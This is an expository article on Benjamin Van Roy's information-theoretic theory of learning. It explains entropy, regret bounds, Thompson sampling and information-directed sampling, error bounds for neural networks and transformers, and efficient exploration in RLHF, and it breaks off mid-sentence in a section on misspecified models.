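# Benjamin Van Roy's information-theoretic framework for machine learning and agents

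## Background: measuring what a learner does not know

Benjamin Van Roy is a professor at Stanford University, where he has taught since 1998. He founded the Efficient Agent Team, DeepMind's first research team in the United States. He works on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by acting and collecting rewards. He and several groups of collaborators have built a theory of learning based on information theory, the mathematics engineers use to measure the information in messages. The theory measures, in bits, how much a learner does not yet know and how much of that it can learn from its data.

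Three works contain most of the framework. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021), a long tutorial by Xiuyuan Lu, Van Roy, Vikranth Dwaracherla, Morteza Ibrahimi, Ian Osband and Zheng Wen, covers agents that have to choose which data to gather. It came out in the journal *Foundations and Trends in Machine Learning* in 2023, according to Van Roy's list of *Publications*. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (2024), a monograph by Hong Jun Jeon and Van Roy, covers prediction, where the data simply arrive and the learner has to forecast what comes next. In its forerunner, *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Supervised Learning* (2022), Jeon, Zhu and Van Roy wanted to estimate how much data deep neural networks need without merely counting parameters and without bounds that explode as layers are added. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of In-Context Learning* (2024),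 by Jeon, Jason D. Lee of Princeton, Qi Lei of New York University and Van Roy, applies the method to large language models, which can pick up a task from a few examples in a prompt.

The common subject is data efficiency, which is how well a learner does with a given amount of data. This matters only moderately in a simulator, where a program learning an arcade game can play another million rounds if it has the computing time. The bottleneck there tends to be the size of the model and the power of the machines. A robot in a warehouse or a dialogue system with real customers can't gather data so freely, because every observation takes real time and every clumsy experiment has real consequences. Lu and colleagues argue that data efficiency often decides whether reinforcement learning works at all in such settings, and that a lack of it had kept the successes of simulated agents from carrying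 over to them.

Agents face a further difficulty that ordinary prediction does not, because their data depend on what they do. An agent that never tries an action never learns what it leads to. Its designer therefore has to decide what information the agent should seek, how to seek it, and what to keep in its limited memory. A communications engineer wants to send as many bits per second as the line allows, but an agent gathers information only to earn reward, and some information is not worth gathering.

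### Information first, then computation

The approach takes its order of work from the history of communication. Before the 1940s, engineers designed encodings largely by rule of thumb, each for a particular medium. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) set aside both the medium and the meaning of the message. Claude Shannon based his theory on the fact that the sender selects one message from a set of possible ones and the receiver does not know in advance which. He could then calculate how fast any noisy channel can carry messages while keeping errors as rare as desired.

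Shannon proved that codes close to this limit exist, but he gave no practical way to build one. As MIT News explains, his proof assigns codes to messages at random, and such a codebook for messages a thousand bits long would not fit on all the hard drives in the world. Practical codes that approach the limit came into use only in the 1990s, but the limit was useful long before then. When modem makers were stuck at 9.6 kilobits per second around 1980, they could have looked up how much faster a telephone line could go, even though nobody yet knew a practical code for approaching that speed.

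Van Roy and his co-authors credit Shannon with the maxim "information first, then computation", and Lu and colleagues think that reinforcement learning developed the opposite way, with computation first. Researchers devised algorithms, scaled them up, and mostly left aside what information an agent should acquire and what it should give up to get it. One exception is Marcus Hutter's "universal" agent, which ignores all computational limits, but it is unclear how to get from it to a practical design. Another is a body of work that proves bounds on the data needed in stylised environments, but its methods do not scale to complex ones.

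Applied to learning, the maxim means starting with an imaginary learner that has unlimited computing power and draws every correct inference from its observations. The first step is to work out how well this learner would do after a given amount of data, and the second is to ask how near a real algorithm comes. In practice, neural networks are trained with stochastic gradient methods, which adjust the parameters in many small steps, and the ideal would be of little practical interest if these methods never approached it. Jeon and Van Roy respond to this concern with an experiment they ran with Yifan Zhu in 2022. They used Adam, a common gradient method, to train networks on data from a randomly generated network with one hidden layer. When the width of the trained network was well chosen, the amount of data needed grew at the rate the theory gives for the ideal learner. This is encouraging,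 though a network with one hidden layer is much simpler than a modern language model.

### Counting missing bits

The ideal learner starts from a prior, which is the set of probabilities that a learner or its designer assigns to the possibilities before seeing any data. Bayes' rule then revises these probabilities as data come in. Most existing machine learning theory is frequentist, meaning it treats the unknown as a fixed quantity and assigns probabilities only to what would happen if one repeated the sampling many times. Van Roy's framework is Bayesian and gives the unknown itself a probability distribution. As a result, two people with different priors can reach different conclusions from the same data. The limit that the ideal learner attains is also a limit on average over the prior, so it may be wrong if the prior is badly wrong.

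Suppose that a prize is in one of eight boxes, and that the prior gives each box a probability of 1/8. The uncertainty about the prize is its entropy, which for an unknown $X$ is

$$H(X) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log_2 \frac{1}{P(x)}.$$

Each of the eight boxes contributes 1/8 × 3, for a total of 3 bits. This is also the number of yes-or-no questions a sensible player needs to get down to one box, because each question can halve the number of boxes left. Shannon showed that, up to the choice of unit, this formula is the only one that meets three conditions: it changes smoothly with the probabilities, grows with the number of equally likely options, and gives the same total when one choice is split into two successive choices. He added that the real justification for the measure lay in its consequences.

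The unit is the bit when logarithms are base 2, a term Shannon credited to the mathematician John Tukey. Natural logarithms give nats, each about 1.44 bits, so the uncertainty about the prize is 3 bits, or 2.08 nats. Lu and colleagues use bits, while Jeon and Van Roy use nats. The choice changes only the scale of the numbers.

Entropy is highest when all the boxes are equally likely. Suppose a rumour raises the probability of box 1 to 1/2 and the other seven share the rest equally. The entropy falls to about 2.40 bits. A player who first asks about box 1, and then splits the remaining boxes as evenly as possible, needs about 2.43 questions on average. This is slightly more than the entropy because the player can't ask a fraction of a question.

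How much is a single question worth? Mutual information answers this. It is the expected reduction in uncertainty about one quantity from observing another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y),$$

where $H(X \mid Y)$ is the entropy of $X$ that remains, on average, once $Y$ is known. Go back to eight equally likely boxes. "Is the prize in boxes 1 to 4?" leaves four boxes whatever the answer, so 2 bits remain and the question has yielded 1 bit. "Is it in box 1?" is more of a gamble. One time in eight the answer is yes and nothing remains to be learned. Seven times in eight it is no, and seven boxes remain, with an entropy of 2.81 bits. The expected remainder is 7/8 × 2.81, or about 2.46 bits, so the question yields only about 0.54. A player who checks the boxes one at a time needs 4.4 questions on average instead of 3. Under the rumour, however, the same question about box 1 would have yielded a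 full bit, since the answer would have been a toss-up. What an observation is worth depends on what the learner already believes.

The last of the basic quantities compares two sets of probabilities. KL divergence measures how far a predicted distribution $Q$ lies from the true one $P$:

$$d_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log_2 \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero only when $P$ and $Q$ agree. It is also asymmetric, being infinite if $Q$ gives zero probability to something that can happen, but finite if $Q$ merely spreads its probability too widely. In the game with the boxes, let $P$ be the player's beliefs after the answer and $Q$ the prior. The divergence is 3 bits after a "yes" to the question about box 1 and only 0.19 bits after a "no", and the average weighted by the probability of each answer is again 0.54 bits. In general, mutual information is the average KL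 divergence between an observer's beliefs after an observation and their beliefs before it. The proofs rely heavily on this identity because it turns statements about learning into statements about the quality of predictions.

### Ignorance and chance

The prize stays in one box throughout, so enough questions remove all the uncertainty. In most learning, some uncertainty remains however much data the learner gathers. A person who has tossed a bent coin ten thousand times knows its bias almost exactly but still cannot predict the next toss. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the environment, and data can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness that remains even when the environment is fully known. Lu and colleagues give the example of an agent that can be plugged into any arcade game. Its uncertainty about which game it will face, and how that game behaves, is epistemic.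 If the game turns out to be Tetris, uncertainty about the shape of the next falling piece is aleatoric, and practice cannot reduce it.

A single forecast can hide whether a learner's uncertainty can be reduced. Suppose one coin is known to be fair, and a trick coin has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. The right forecast for the next toss is 50% heads for both coins. But one toss of the trick coin reveals which kind it is, a gain of 1 bit, while a toss of the fair coin gives no information about the coin. Van Roy points out in *Research* that an ordinary neural network cannot express this distinction because it returns one output for each input. An agent built on such a network cannot directly tell which experiments are worth running.

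The three works measure prediction error by log-loss, which is the logarithm of one over the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Most deep networks are trained to minimise it. A forecaster who gave the winning box a probability of 1/8 loses 3 bits, one who gave it 1/2 loses 1 bit, and one who gave it zero has an infinite loss. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities gets the lowest average loss by reporting them.

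Log-loss also separates the loss due to ignorance from the loss due to chance. Suppose a coin lands heads 75% of the time. A forecaster who knows this still loses 0.81 bits per toss on average, which is the entropy of the toss. Predicting 50% instead raises the loss to 1 bit. The extra 0.19 bits is the KL divergence between the true probabilities and the forecast, and it is the only part of the loss that learning could remove. Jeon and Van Roy therefore use this excess as their measure of error and prove that, for an ideal learner, the total excess equals the information it gains from the data.

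### Acting under uncertainty

The multi-armed bandit, named after a row of slot machines, is the simplest setting in which an agent has to act and learn at once. The agent repeatedly picks one of several options with unknown payoffs and receives a reward. Each choice affects the immediate reward and what the agent knows, but not the options themselves. In the coin-tossing environment in Lu and colleagues, for example, the agent chooses one of several possibly biased coins to toss at each step.

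Suppose an agent chooses between two coins for each of 100 tosses and earns a reward of 1 for every head. The first coin is known to be fair. The second lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, and the prior gives the two possibilities equal odds. Someone who knew the second coin's bias would toss it every time if it favored heads, collecting 80 heads on average, and would otherwise toss the fair coin, collecting 50. Averaged over the prior, that is 65 heads. Regret is the expected total reward an agent loses compared with such an optimal policy, also averaged over the prior. Any agent that ignores the outcomes of its tosses collects 50 heads on average, so its regret is 15. An agent that tosses the uncertain coin five times, then stays with it if most of those tosses came up heads and otherwise switches to the fair coin, has a regret of about 2.4.

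Five test tosses happen to suit this problem, but Thompson sampling, which Van Roy calls a popular heuristic for exploration, doesn't require choosing a number in advance. At each step the agent draws one plausible environment at random, in proportion to its current beliefs, and acts as if it were real, so it explores less as it becomes more certain. Here the agent at first draws an environment with a good second coin half the time, and tosses that coin when it does. If the toss comes up heads, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the coin is good from 50% to 80%, so the agent then chooses it 80% of the time. A second head raises the probability to 94%.

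Thompson sampling is not a perfect rule, as the first toss shows. Both coins initially offer the same expected reward, and both fall short of the optimal choice by 0.15 heads on average. A toss of the uncertain coin yields about 0.28 bits about its bias and a toss of the fair coin yields none, yet Thompson sampling picks the fair coin half the time. Lu and colleagues judge an agent's choices by an information ratio, which divides the squared expected loss of reward by the bits gained about whatever the agent has set out to learn.

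## Reinforcement learning: what an agent should try to learn

The agent with the two coins only had to learn whether the second coin favoured heads, which is one bit. Most environments contain more information than that. An agent that will face one of 64 familiar arcade games needs at most 6 bits to identify the game, but a robot that might have to work in any building faces more possible environments than anyone could list. Even one coin has infinite entropy if its bias can be any number between 0 and 1, because stating such a number exactly takes infinitely many digits. No agent with finite memory and a finite lifetime can learn all of this, so Lu and colleagues ask what information it should keep and what it should seek out.

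### Keeping information and seeking it

An agent that gathers information indiscriminately can spend its whole life doing so. Lu and colleagues cite the "noisy TV" study of Burda and colleagues (2019), in which a curiosity-driven agent kept watching a television with ever-changing images and learned nothing useful. Counting bits correctly would only partly solve this problem. An ideal learner gains nothing from watching pure static, which is aleatoric, but it can gain many bits about the environment from a television with a long, fixed schedule of programmes, and none of them earn any reward. Ronald Howard made the general point in 1966 that if losing everything on the stock market and eating whale steak for supper are equally probable, news of either carries the same information.

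Lu and colleagues distinguish the information an agent retains from the information it seeks. The agent retains only information about the environment proxy, a simplified account of the environment. For DQN, DeepMind's agent for Atari games, the proxy is an estimate of the future reward from each joystick move, and the agent can forget whatever else it saw on the screen. The agent seeks information about the learning target, written χ, such as which action is best. The target is a function of the proxy, so it never contains more information about the environment than the proxy does.

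An agent may need to keep more information than it seeks. Suppose it wants to know which of two coins is more likely to land heads, and stores only the probability that each is, currently 50%. Coin 1 then lands heads. The agent should raise coin 1's probability, but the right amount depends on how many times it has already tossed the coins, which it did not store. Lu and colleagues suggest that this may be why methods that store only a policy use data so inefficiently. Yet it would be wasteful for an agent to seek everything in the proxy. If a robot knows that half the rooms in a building would wreck it, it should stay out of them rather than try to learn their layout.

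A good target $\chi$ contains few bits of information, $I(\chi;\mathcal{E})$, about the environment $\mathcal{E}$. An agent that knew $\chi$ should also be able to follow a low-regret policy, called the target policy $\pi_\chi$.

### The price of a bit

Let $\Delta_t$ be the reward that the agent expects to lose at step $t$ compared with the target policy, and $g_t$ the number of bits it gains about χ. The information ratio is

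$$\Gamma_t = \frac{\Delta_t^2}{g_t}.$$

Daniel Russo and Van Roy introduced the ratio to analyse Thompson sampling. *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling* (2014), also by them, bases a new way of choosing actions on it. In the two-coin example, the ratio for the first toss is 0.08 with the uncertain coin, infinite with the fair one, and 0.16 for Thompson sampling, which picks between them at random.

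If the ratio never exceeds some number Γ, an agent that loses Δ in a step must gain at least Δ²/Γ bits about its target. It cannot go on losing that much for ever, because the target contains only so many bits. The regret bound of Lu and colleagues turns this into a formula. Over $T$ steps, the agent's regret is at most its total loss against the target policy, plus the target policy's own regret:

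$$\text{Regret}(\text{agent}) \le \sum_t \Delta_t + \text{Regret}(\pi_\chi).$$

(Steps at which the agent outdoes the target policy count as zero loss, hence the inequality.) By the definition of the ratio, each loss $\Delta_t$ equals $\sqrt{\Gamma_t\, g_t}$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

$$\sum_t \sqrt{\Gamma_t\, g_t} \le \sqrt{\sum_t g_t \,\sum_t \Gamma_t}.$$

Finally, the gains $g_t$ cannot add up to more than the agent lacked at the start, which is $I(\chi;\mathcal{E})$. This step assumes that the agent never forgets anything about its target. The result is

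$$\text{Regret}(\text{agent}) \le \sqrt{I(\chi;\mathcal{E}) \sum_t \Gamma_t} + \text{Regret}(\pi_\chi).$$

Some actions yield information only later, as when a robot has to go down a corridor to see what is at the end. For these cases, Lu and colleagues average the information gain over the next several steps, and the same argument still holds.

The bound holds for any agent, but it is useful only if the ratio is limited. For Thompson sampling in a bandit with $A$ actions and rewards between 0 and 1, Russo and Van Roy proved that the ratio never exceeds $(\ln 2 / 2)\,A$, or about 0.35 per action. With two coins, 100 tosses and one bit to learn, the bound is 8.3 heads. That is less than the 15 heads an agent would lose if it learned nothing, but more than the 2.4 lost by the simple rule of five test tosses.

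### Five thousand arms

Lu and colleagues also consider a bandit with 5,000 arms, whose mean rewards are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The agent has 1,000 steps, too few to try every arm once. Every arm is equally likely to be the best, so identifying the best one takes log₂ 5,000, or about 12.3, bits of information. The paper's formula for Thompson sampling then gives a regret bound of about 4,600. This bound is uninformative because each step adds at most 1 to the regret, so the total cannot exceed 1,000.

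The agent could instead settle for a good enough arm, which the literature calls satisficing. The target becomes the first arm on the list whose mean reward is within 0.1 of the best. About one arm in ten qualifies, so the agent seldom has to look far down the list. By the paper's formulas, this target contains at most 4.8 bits, and the limit on the information ratio drops from about 1,730 to 112. The learning term of the bound is then about 730. The target policy itself may lose up to 0.1 per step, or 100 in all, for a total of roughly 830. Most of the improvement comes from the lower limit on the information ratio, which fell fifteenfold, while the number of bits fell by less than two thirds.

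This is still a weak guarantee. Picking arms at random would lose only about 500, and no choice of tolerance brings the bound below about 650. The bound is more useful as a guide to design. Lu and colleagues simulated the problem 200 times with a version of Thompson sampling that seeks the satisficing arm. As they raised the tolerance from zero, the average regret fell rapidly, then rose again once the reward given up outweighed the time saved. The bound follows the same pattern. But satisficing doesn't always help. If only one arm gives a reward, no other arm is good enough to settle for.

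### Information-directed sampling

At each step, information-directed sampling (IDS) chooses action probabilities that minimise the information ratio under the agent's current beliefs. It never needs to randomise between more than two actions, which keeps the computation manageable. Thompson sampling keeps the ratio within limits but is not designed to minimise it. Since the ratio for IDS is at most that of Thompson sampling, the bandit bounds above also hold for IDS.

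Computing the exact information gain is too slow in larger environments. Lu and colleagues therefore use variance as a proxy, treating an action as informative if the agent's plausible estimates of its consequences vary widely. Most of their agents represent these estimates with an ensemble, a set of neural networks that learn from the same data but start from different random settings.

Lu and colleagues first compared the agents on DeepSea, a grid in which the agent moves down one row per step, going either left or right. The reward is in the far corner, which the agent reaches only by moving right every time. With $N$ rows, an agent that explores by occasional random moves needs more than $2^N$ episodes on average, which is over a million for 20 rows. Lu and colleagues ran each agent for only 10,000 episodes. The number of episodes needed did not grow exponentially with $N$ for either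 IDS or Thompson sampling, and IDS had no clear advantage.

Lu and colleagues showed the advantage of information-directed sampling (IDS) over Thompson sampling in a bandit with 128 arms, exactly one of which gives a reward. They added probes, which are extra actions that each test a block of arms, such as half of them, and give half the reward if the block contains the winning arm. A probe can never be the best action, so Thompson sampling never uses one and tries the arms singly, which takes about 64 pulls on average. Seven probes are enough to find the winner by repeated halving. The first probe yields 1 bit for an expected loss of 0.75, while a first pull of a single arm yields 0.07 bits for a loss of 0.99. The ratio of squared loss to bits gained is therefore 0.56 for the probe and about 15 for the single arm. Over 100 runs with different random seeds, IDS had far less regret than Thompson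 sampling. In larger versions of the problem, its learning time grew only with the logarithm of the number of arms.

A third experiment replaced the probes with one action that gives no reward but reveals the best arm. Any sensible player would take this action first, but Thompson sampling never took it, and neither did a version of IDS whose target was the reward of each action. The revealing action's reward is always zero and so has no variance, which made the variance-based estimate of its information gain zero too. IDS succeeded only when its target also included the revealed observation. The earlier version of IDS failed largely because of the variance shortcut, since an exact calculation would have shown that the action provides all the missing bits about the best arm.

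### Limits and later proofs

Lu and colleagues found that IDS can fail to seek useful information. Once the agent is certain that some action is optimal in its current situation, the expected loss of that action is zero. Its information ratio is then also zero, and no other action can have a lower one, however much information it would provide. They built a chain of states with exits along the way, one of which gives a reward. The last state reveals which exit that is but gives no reward itself. The agent went as far as the state before the last and exited there every time, because it knew that doing so incurred no loss. Lu and colleagues fixed this by adding a small constant to the squared loss, which they call pessimism. The agent then went on to the last state, and its learning time no longer grew with the length of the chain. Constants of widely different sizes worked, though they have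 no principle for choosing one.

Less has been proved about problems where actions have delayed consequences. Lu and colleagues give a regret bound for Thompson sampling on a ring of locations, where the agent does not know how likely each action is to move it one way or the other. The bound depends on an "optimism conjecture" that they believe but have not proved. For IDS, they proved a bound only for a simple chain with one unknown bit.

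Hao and Lattimore (2022) closed part of this gap in *Regret Bounds for Information-Directed Reinforcement Learning* by proving a regret bound for IDS that needs no such conjecture. The bound applies to any episodic environment with finitely many states and actions, and to every prior that treats the stages of an episode as independent. It grows with the square root of the number of episodes. The result also covers Thompson sampling. However, the bound is very loose. For ten states, two actions and episodes of ten steps, it drops below the largest possible regret only after some 70 million episodes.

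Hao and Lattimore's IDS also differs from the one that Lu and colleagues ran. It chooses a whole policy at the start of each episode, and searching for that policy may take exponential time. A variant that maximises expected reward plus a multiple of the information gain has the same guarantee and needs only standard planning methods. Hao and Lattimore point out that the step-by-step version has no general guarantee. They also found that aiming to learn a simplified environment, instead of the whole one, gave a tighter bound, which supports the idea of a learning target.

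All the test environments are deliberately stylised. Lu and colleagues argue that simple problems isolate one difficulty at a time and show how learning time grows with problem size. This is a fair way to show that a mechanism works, but it doesn't show how often real problems offer anything as convenient as a probe. Nikolov and colleagues had already provided some evidence from richer settings by improving DQN's Atari scores with a method inspired by IDS.

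The analysis also assumes that the target stays the same throughout. Lu and colleagues give the example of an agent with limited memory that moves to another country and should forget much of what it knew about the old one, but the last step of the proof fails if the agent forgets.

### Letting the agent choose its target

In the example with 5,000 arms, a person had to pick the tolerance of 0.1, and a good choice requires some knowledge of the problem. Arumugam and Van Roy (2021), in *Deciding What to Learn*, hand the choice to the agent. At every step their agent looks for the target action that minimises

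$$I(\mathcal{E};\tilde{A}) + \beta \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[(\text{shortfall of } \tilde{A})^2\big],$$

where the first term is the number of bits needed to identify the target action $\tilde{A}$, and the shortfall is the reward it gives up compared with the best action. This is the trade-off behind the rate-distortion function, the least information needed to keep an error below a chosen level, and a standard algorithm from the 1970s solves it. The agent then acts as in Thompson sampling, but draws the target action in place of the best one. The designer sets only β, the price of lost reward in bits. With β near zero the agent acts at random, and with a very large β it behaves like ordinary Thompson sampling.

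Arumugam and Van Roy proved a regret bound that holds for every possible target action at once. Up to constants, the agent's regret is therefore within the bound for the best target a designer could have picked by hand, provided β suits the problem. In bandits with up to 250 arms, averaged over 10 random seeds, some values of β led the agent to the best arm sooner than Thompson sampling did. If β was too small, the agent settled permanently on a worse arm. Arumugam and Van Roy also let β vary with the information ratio, which helped markedly when rewards were 0 or 1 but only marginally when they followed a bell curve. These results do not cover problems in which actions have delayed consequences.

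### Exploration with human feedback

Van Roy's group has since applied these ideas to language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better of two answers to a prompt, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Each comparison takes someone's time. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024), Dwaracherla and colleagues found that using the reward model's uncertainty to choose comparisons improved the reward model considerably, but they left the language model unchanged.

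In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated both models as the choices came in. They used Gemma, a language model with nine billion parameters, and gave its reward model an ensemble of 100 small additional networks. For each prompt, the language model generated sixteen answers. The algorithm then selected for comparison the two answers whose predicted choice had the highest variance across the ensemble. With fewer than 20,000 choices, this method performed as well as a conventional one that had used 200,000.

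Exploration explains only part of that tenfold gain, because the conventional method collected all its comparisons from the original model, while the new one kept learning from its own improving answers. A larger reward model, trained on real human feedback, simulated the human choices and also judged the results. Asghari and colleagues project that with a million choices the new method would match what the conventional one achieves with a billion, a thousandfold gain. That figure is much less certain than the tenfold one because they extended the conventional method's curve about 5,000 times beyond the range they had tested. According to Stanford University's *Benjamin Van Roy*, Google products already use the group's technology to adapt language models to human feedback.

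The rule for choosing comparisons contains no term for lost reward, so the algorithm does not minimise an information ratio. Leaving out that term makes sense while the model is in training, when a poor answer takes no more effort to judge than a good one. In *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling*, Qi, Yang and colleagues (2025) kept the trade-off between lost reward and information gained. They proved a regret bound of the familiar form for an agent that learns a simplified environment and accepts a small loss per round.

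It also matters which uncertainty a comparison resolves. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, proved that methods that favour answers that might be excellent can keep collecting uninformative comparisons for an exponentially long time. They propose asking about the differences in reward that matter most for improving the policy, which amounts to choosing a narrower learning target. The rule of Asghari and colleagues instead selects the pair of answers the ensemble disagrees about most, even if both are mediocre and the choice between the two best is still open.

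## Prediction: how error depends on the information in the data

Unlike a bandit agent, the learner in the prediction problems that Jeon and Van Roy study doesn't choose its own data or weigh information against reward. As a result, an exact equation relates its error to the information in the data, whereas Lu and colleagues have an inequality relating regret to bits of information.

### Error equals information

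An unknown quantity θ, such as the bias of a coin or the weights of a neural network, determines the probabilities of the data. At step $t$, the learner uses the history $H_t$ of everything observed so far, including the current input if the problem has inputs, to assign probabilities to the next outcome $Y_{t+1}$. A forecaster who also knew θ would assign the true probabilities $P_t^*$. The learner's error is the expected KL divergence between $P_t^*$ and its own forecast.

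The ideal learner averages the forecasts for every possible θ, weighted by its current beliefs. Call the result $\hat{P}_t$. Using any other forecast $Q$ adds an expected loss of $d_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat{P}_t \,\|\, Q)$, which is never negative, so no learner can do better on average. The central theorem gives this learner's average error over $T$ steps:

$$\mathcal{L}_T = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathbb{E}\big[d_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_t^* \,\|\, \hat{P}_t)\big] = \frac{I(H_T;\theta)}{T}.$$

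The proof starts from how the forecast would change if the learner were told θ: it would go from $\hat{P}_t$ to $P_t^*$. The average KL divergence of such a change is a mutual information, so the expected error at step $t$ is $I(Y_{t+1};\theta \mid H_t)$. Because mutual information is symmetric, this is also the information the next outcome provides about θ. The inputs, by assumption, add no further information about θ. By the chain rule, the information in a sequence is the sum of what each item adds to the earlier ones. The errors therefore sum to $I(H_T;\theta)$, and dividing by $T$ gives the result.

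Each nat of information the ideal learner gains therefore adds exactly one nat to its total error. With the trick coin, the learner's only error is one bit on the first toss, so its average error over $T$ tosses is $1/T$ bits.

A less trivial case is an unknown number θ whose prior is a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Each observation is θ plus independent noise, also of variance 1. After $t$ observations the learner's remaining uncertainty about θ has variance $1/(t+1)$. Its forecast of the next observation therefore has variance $1 + 1/(t+1)$, while the clairvoyant's has variance 1. For bell curves, the information gained is half the logarithm of the ratio of these variances:

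$$I(Y_{t+1};\theta \mid H_t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{t+2}{t+1}.$$

The first observation yields 0.35 nats, the tenth 0.048 and the hundredth 0.005. Adding the terms gives a total of ½ ln(1 + T), because each numerator cancels the next denominator. The total is 2.31 nats after 100 observations, for an average error of 0.023, and 3.45 nats after 1,000, for an average of 0.0035. The last 900 observations provide about half as much information as the first 100.

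### Unknowns with infinitely many digits

If θ has finite entropy, the data can contain at most $H(\theta)$ of information about it, so the average error is at most $H(\theta)/T$. This bound is useless for continuous unknowns such as network weights, because their entropy is infinite. Differential entropy, the textbook substitute, which replaces the sum in entropy's definition with an integral, does not solve the problem. It can be negative, and it changes with the unit of measurement, so a length would contain a different amount of information in metres than in feet.

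The way out is that a good forecast needs only the first few digits. Suppose a forecaster knows only an approximation $\tilde{\theta}$, and that this raises its average error over $T$ steps by at most ε. The rate-distortion function $H_{\varepsilon,T}(\theta)$ is the smallest amount of information, $I(\theta;\tilde{\theta})$, that any such approximation can contain. Jeon and Van Roy prove that it limits the ideal learner's error on both sides:

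$$\sup_{\varepsilon \ge 0}\, \min\left\{\frac{H_{\varepsilon,T}(\theta)}{T},\, \varepsilon\right\} \;\le\; \mathcal{L}_T \;\le\; \inf_{\varepsilon \ge 0}\left(\frac{H_{\varepsilon,T}(\theta)}{T} + \varepsilon\right).$$

The upper bound comes from splitting the information in the data into information about the approximation, which is at most $H_{\varepsilon,T}(\theta)$, and information about the neglected digits, which is at most ε per step. For the lower bound, if the data contain less than $H_{\varepsilon,T}(\theta)$ of information about θ, then a second data set of the same kind, used as an approximation to θ, contains too little information to bring the error down to ε. A learner without that second data set can do no better, so its error is at least ε. If some ε makes the two terms equal, the upper bound is at most twice the lower bound.

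In the bell-curve example with 100 observations, the bounds are 0.017 and 0.028 nats, and the exact value is 0.023. The approximation of θ used for the upper bound contains 2.3 nats and leaves θ uncertain by about 0.1. From 100 noisy observations, one can learn θ to roughly one decimal place, which is also roughly the precision needed for forecasting over that period.

### From regression to transformers

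To apply the theorem to a particular model, one has to find an approximation that takes few nats to describe, and count those nats. In linear regression, the output is a weighted sum of $d$ inputs plus noise, and the weights are unknown. The ideal learner's error is of order $d/T$ up to logarithmic factors, which agrees with classical statistics. This is the only model for which Jeon and Van Roy worked out both an upper and a lower bound. Their other results are upper bounds, so they show how much data is enough but not how much is necessary.

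Logistic regression predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum. The bound is

$$\mathcal{L}_T \le \frac{d}{2T}\left(1 + \ln\Big(1 + \frac{T}{4d}\Big)\right),$$

or 0.021 nats for 100 weights and 10,000 observations. Under their prior, a forecaster who always answers 50% has an error of at most 0.125, so the bound is informative from about nine observations per weight.

For a neural network with $P$ weights in $L$ layers and output noise of variance σ², the bound has much the same form:

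$$\mathcal{L}_T \le \frac{P}{2T}\left(1 + \ln\Big(1 + \frac{2LT}{\sigma^2 P}\Big)\right).$$

Depth appears only inside the logarithm. With a million weights, ten layers, noise of variance 1 and 100 million observations, the bound is 0.043 nats. Spreading the same million weights over twenty layers raises it only to 0.046, whereas bounds from the older worst-case theory would double, because they grow with the number of weights times the number of layers. In the worst case, a small error in an early layer can grow exponentially through later layers, but the prior here scales the weights so that, on average, a layer does not magnify errors in its input.

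This still requires more observations than weights, and deep networks often learn with fewer. Jeon and Van Roy therefore study a network with one hidden layer of infinitely many neurons. A bound based on the number of parameters would be useless here, but the prior, a Dirichlet process with scale parameter $K$, concentrates most of the output weight on relatively few neurons. They approximate the network by drawing $m$ neurons at random in proportion to their weight, with a mean squared error of at most $K/m$. With $K = 10$, a thousand draws reduce this bound to 0.01 and select fewer than 50 different neurons. For $d$ inputs, the learner's error is of order $dK/T$, up to logarithmic factors. An infinite network can thus be easy to learn if few of its parameters matter, though here the prior guarantees that in advance.

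In all these models the observations are independent once θ is known, but in text each word depends on the ones before. Earlier bounds for sequences usually assume a mixing time, which limits how long the past influences the future, so that distant parts of the data can be treated as nearly independent. A novel whose last chapter depends on a detail in the first would violate this assumption. The proof above does not need the assumption, because the chain rule holds for any sequence. The clairvoyant sees the same history as the learner, so long memory in the data does not by itself add to the error. If each bit in a sequence depends on the previous $k$ bits through $kd$ weights, the bound is the one for logistic regression with $d$ replaced by $kd$.

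Jeon and Van Roy also consider sequences generated by a transformer, the architecture behind language models, with only attention layers and random weights. The error bound is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of layers, divided by $T$. It grows only logarithmically with the context length, which is the number of earlier tokens the model uses to generate the next one. The number of layers again appears as an extra factor because they could not show that attention layers don't magnify errors on average.

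The bound is too loose to be useful numerically. With 20 layers, a vocabulary and an embedding dimension of 1,000 each, and a context of 1,000 words, it is about 0.09 nats after 100 billion words. The model limits the final scores so tightly that no word is ever more than about four times as likely as another, so a forecaster who gives every word the same probability already has an error below 0.01. The theorem is still informative about how the required data grow with the size of the model, and it shows that such a result can hold even when words depend on one another.

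### When the learner's model is wrong

So far the learner's prior has been the true one. If the prior is wrong but rules nothing out, the learner's total additional error is at most the KL divergence between the true prior and its own. In the bell-curve example, if the learner expects θ to be around 3 instead of 0, a mistake of three standard deviations, the total additional error is at most 4.5 nats. Over 100 observations, this adds at most 0.045 to an average error of 0.023. Over 1,000 observations, it adds at most 0.0045 to the average error.

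When a model is misspecified in the strict sense, meaning it cannot represent the truth, the error bound includes a term that more data do not reduce. This term is the error of the best approximation the model can represent. Jeon and Van Roy's example is a regression that ignores one of its $d$ inputs. With ten inputs and noise of variance 0.01, the permanent error is 5 nats per forecast. If the learner also assumes enough extra noise to account for the missing input's effect, the permanent error falls to 1.2 nats. The error falls because the learner is no longer overconfident, although its central predictions are no better.

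Large language models are presumably misspecified in this sense, since bigger ones keep doing better. This raises a practical problem for anyone with a fixed computing budget $C$, which Jeon and Van Roy measure as the number of parameters times the number of training examples. A bigger model can represent more, but it leaves the budget for fewer examples. They analyse a case in which an infinitely wide network like the one above generates yes-or-no labels and the learner uses a network with only $n$ hidden neurons, or about $dn$ parameters. The error is at most

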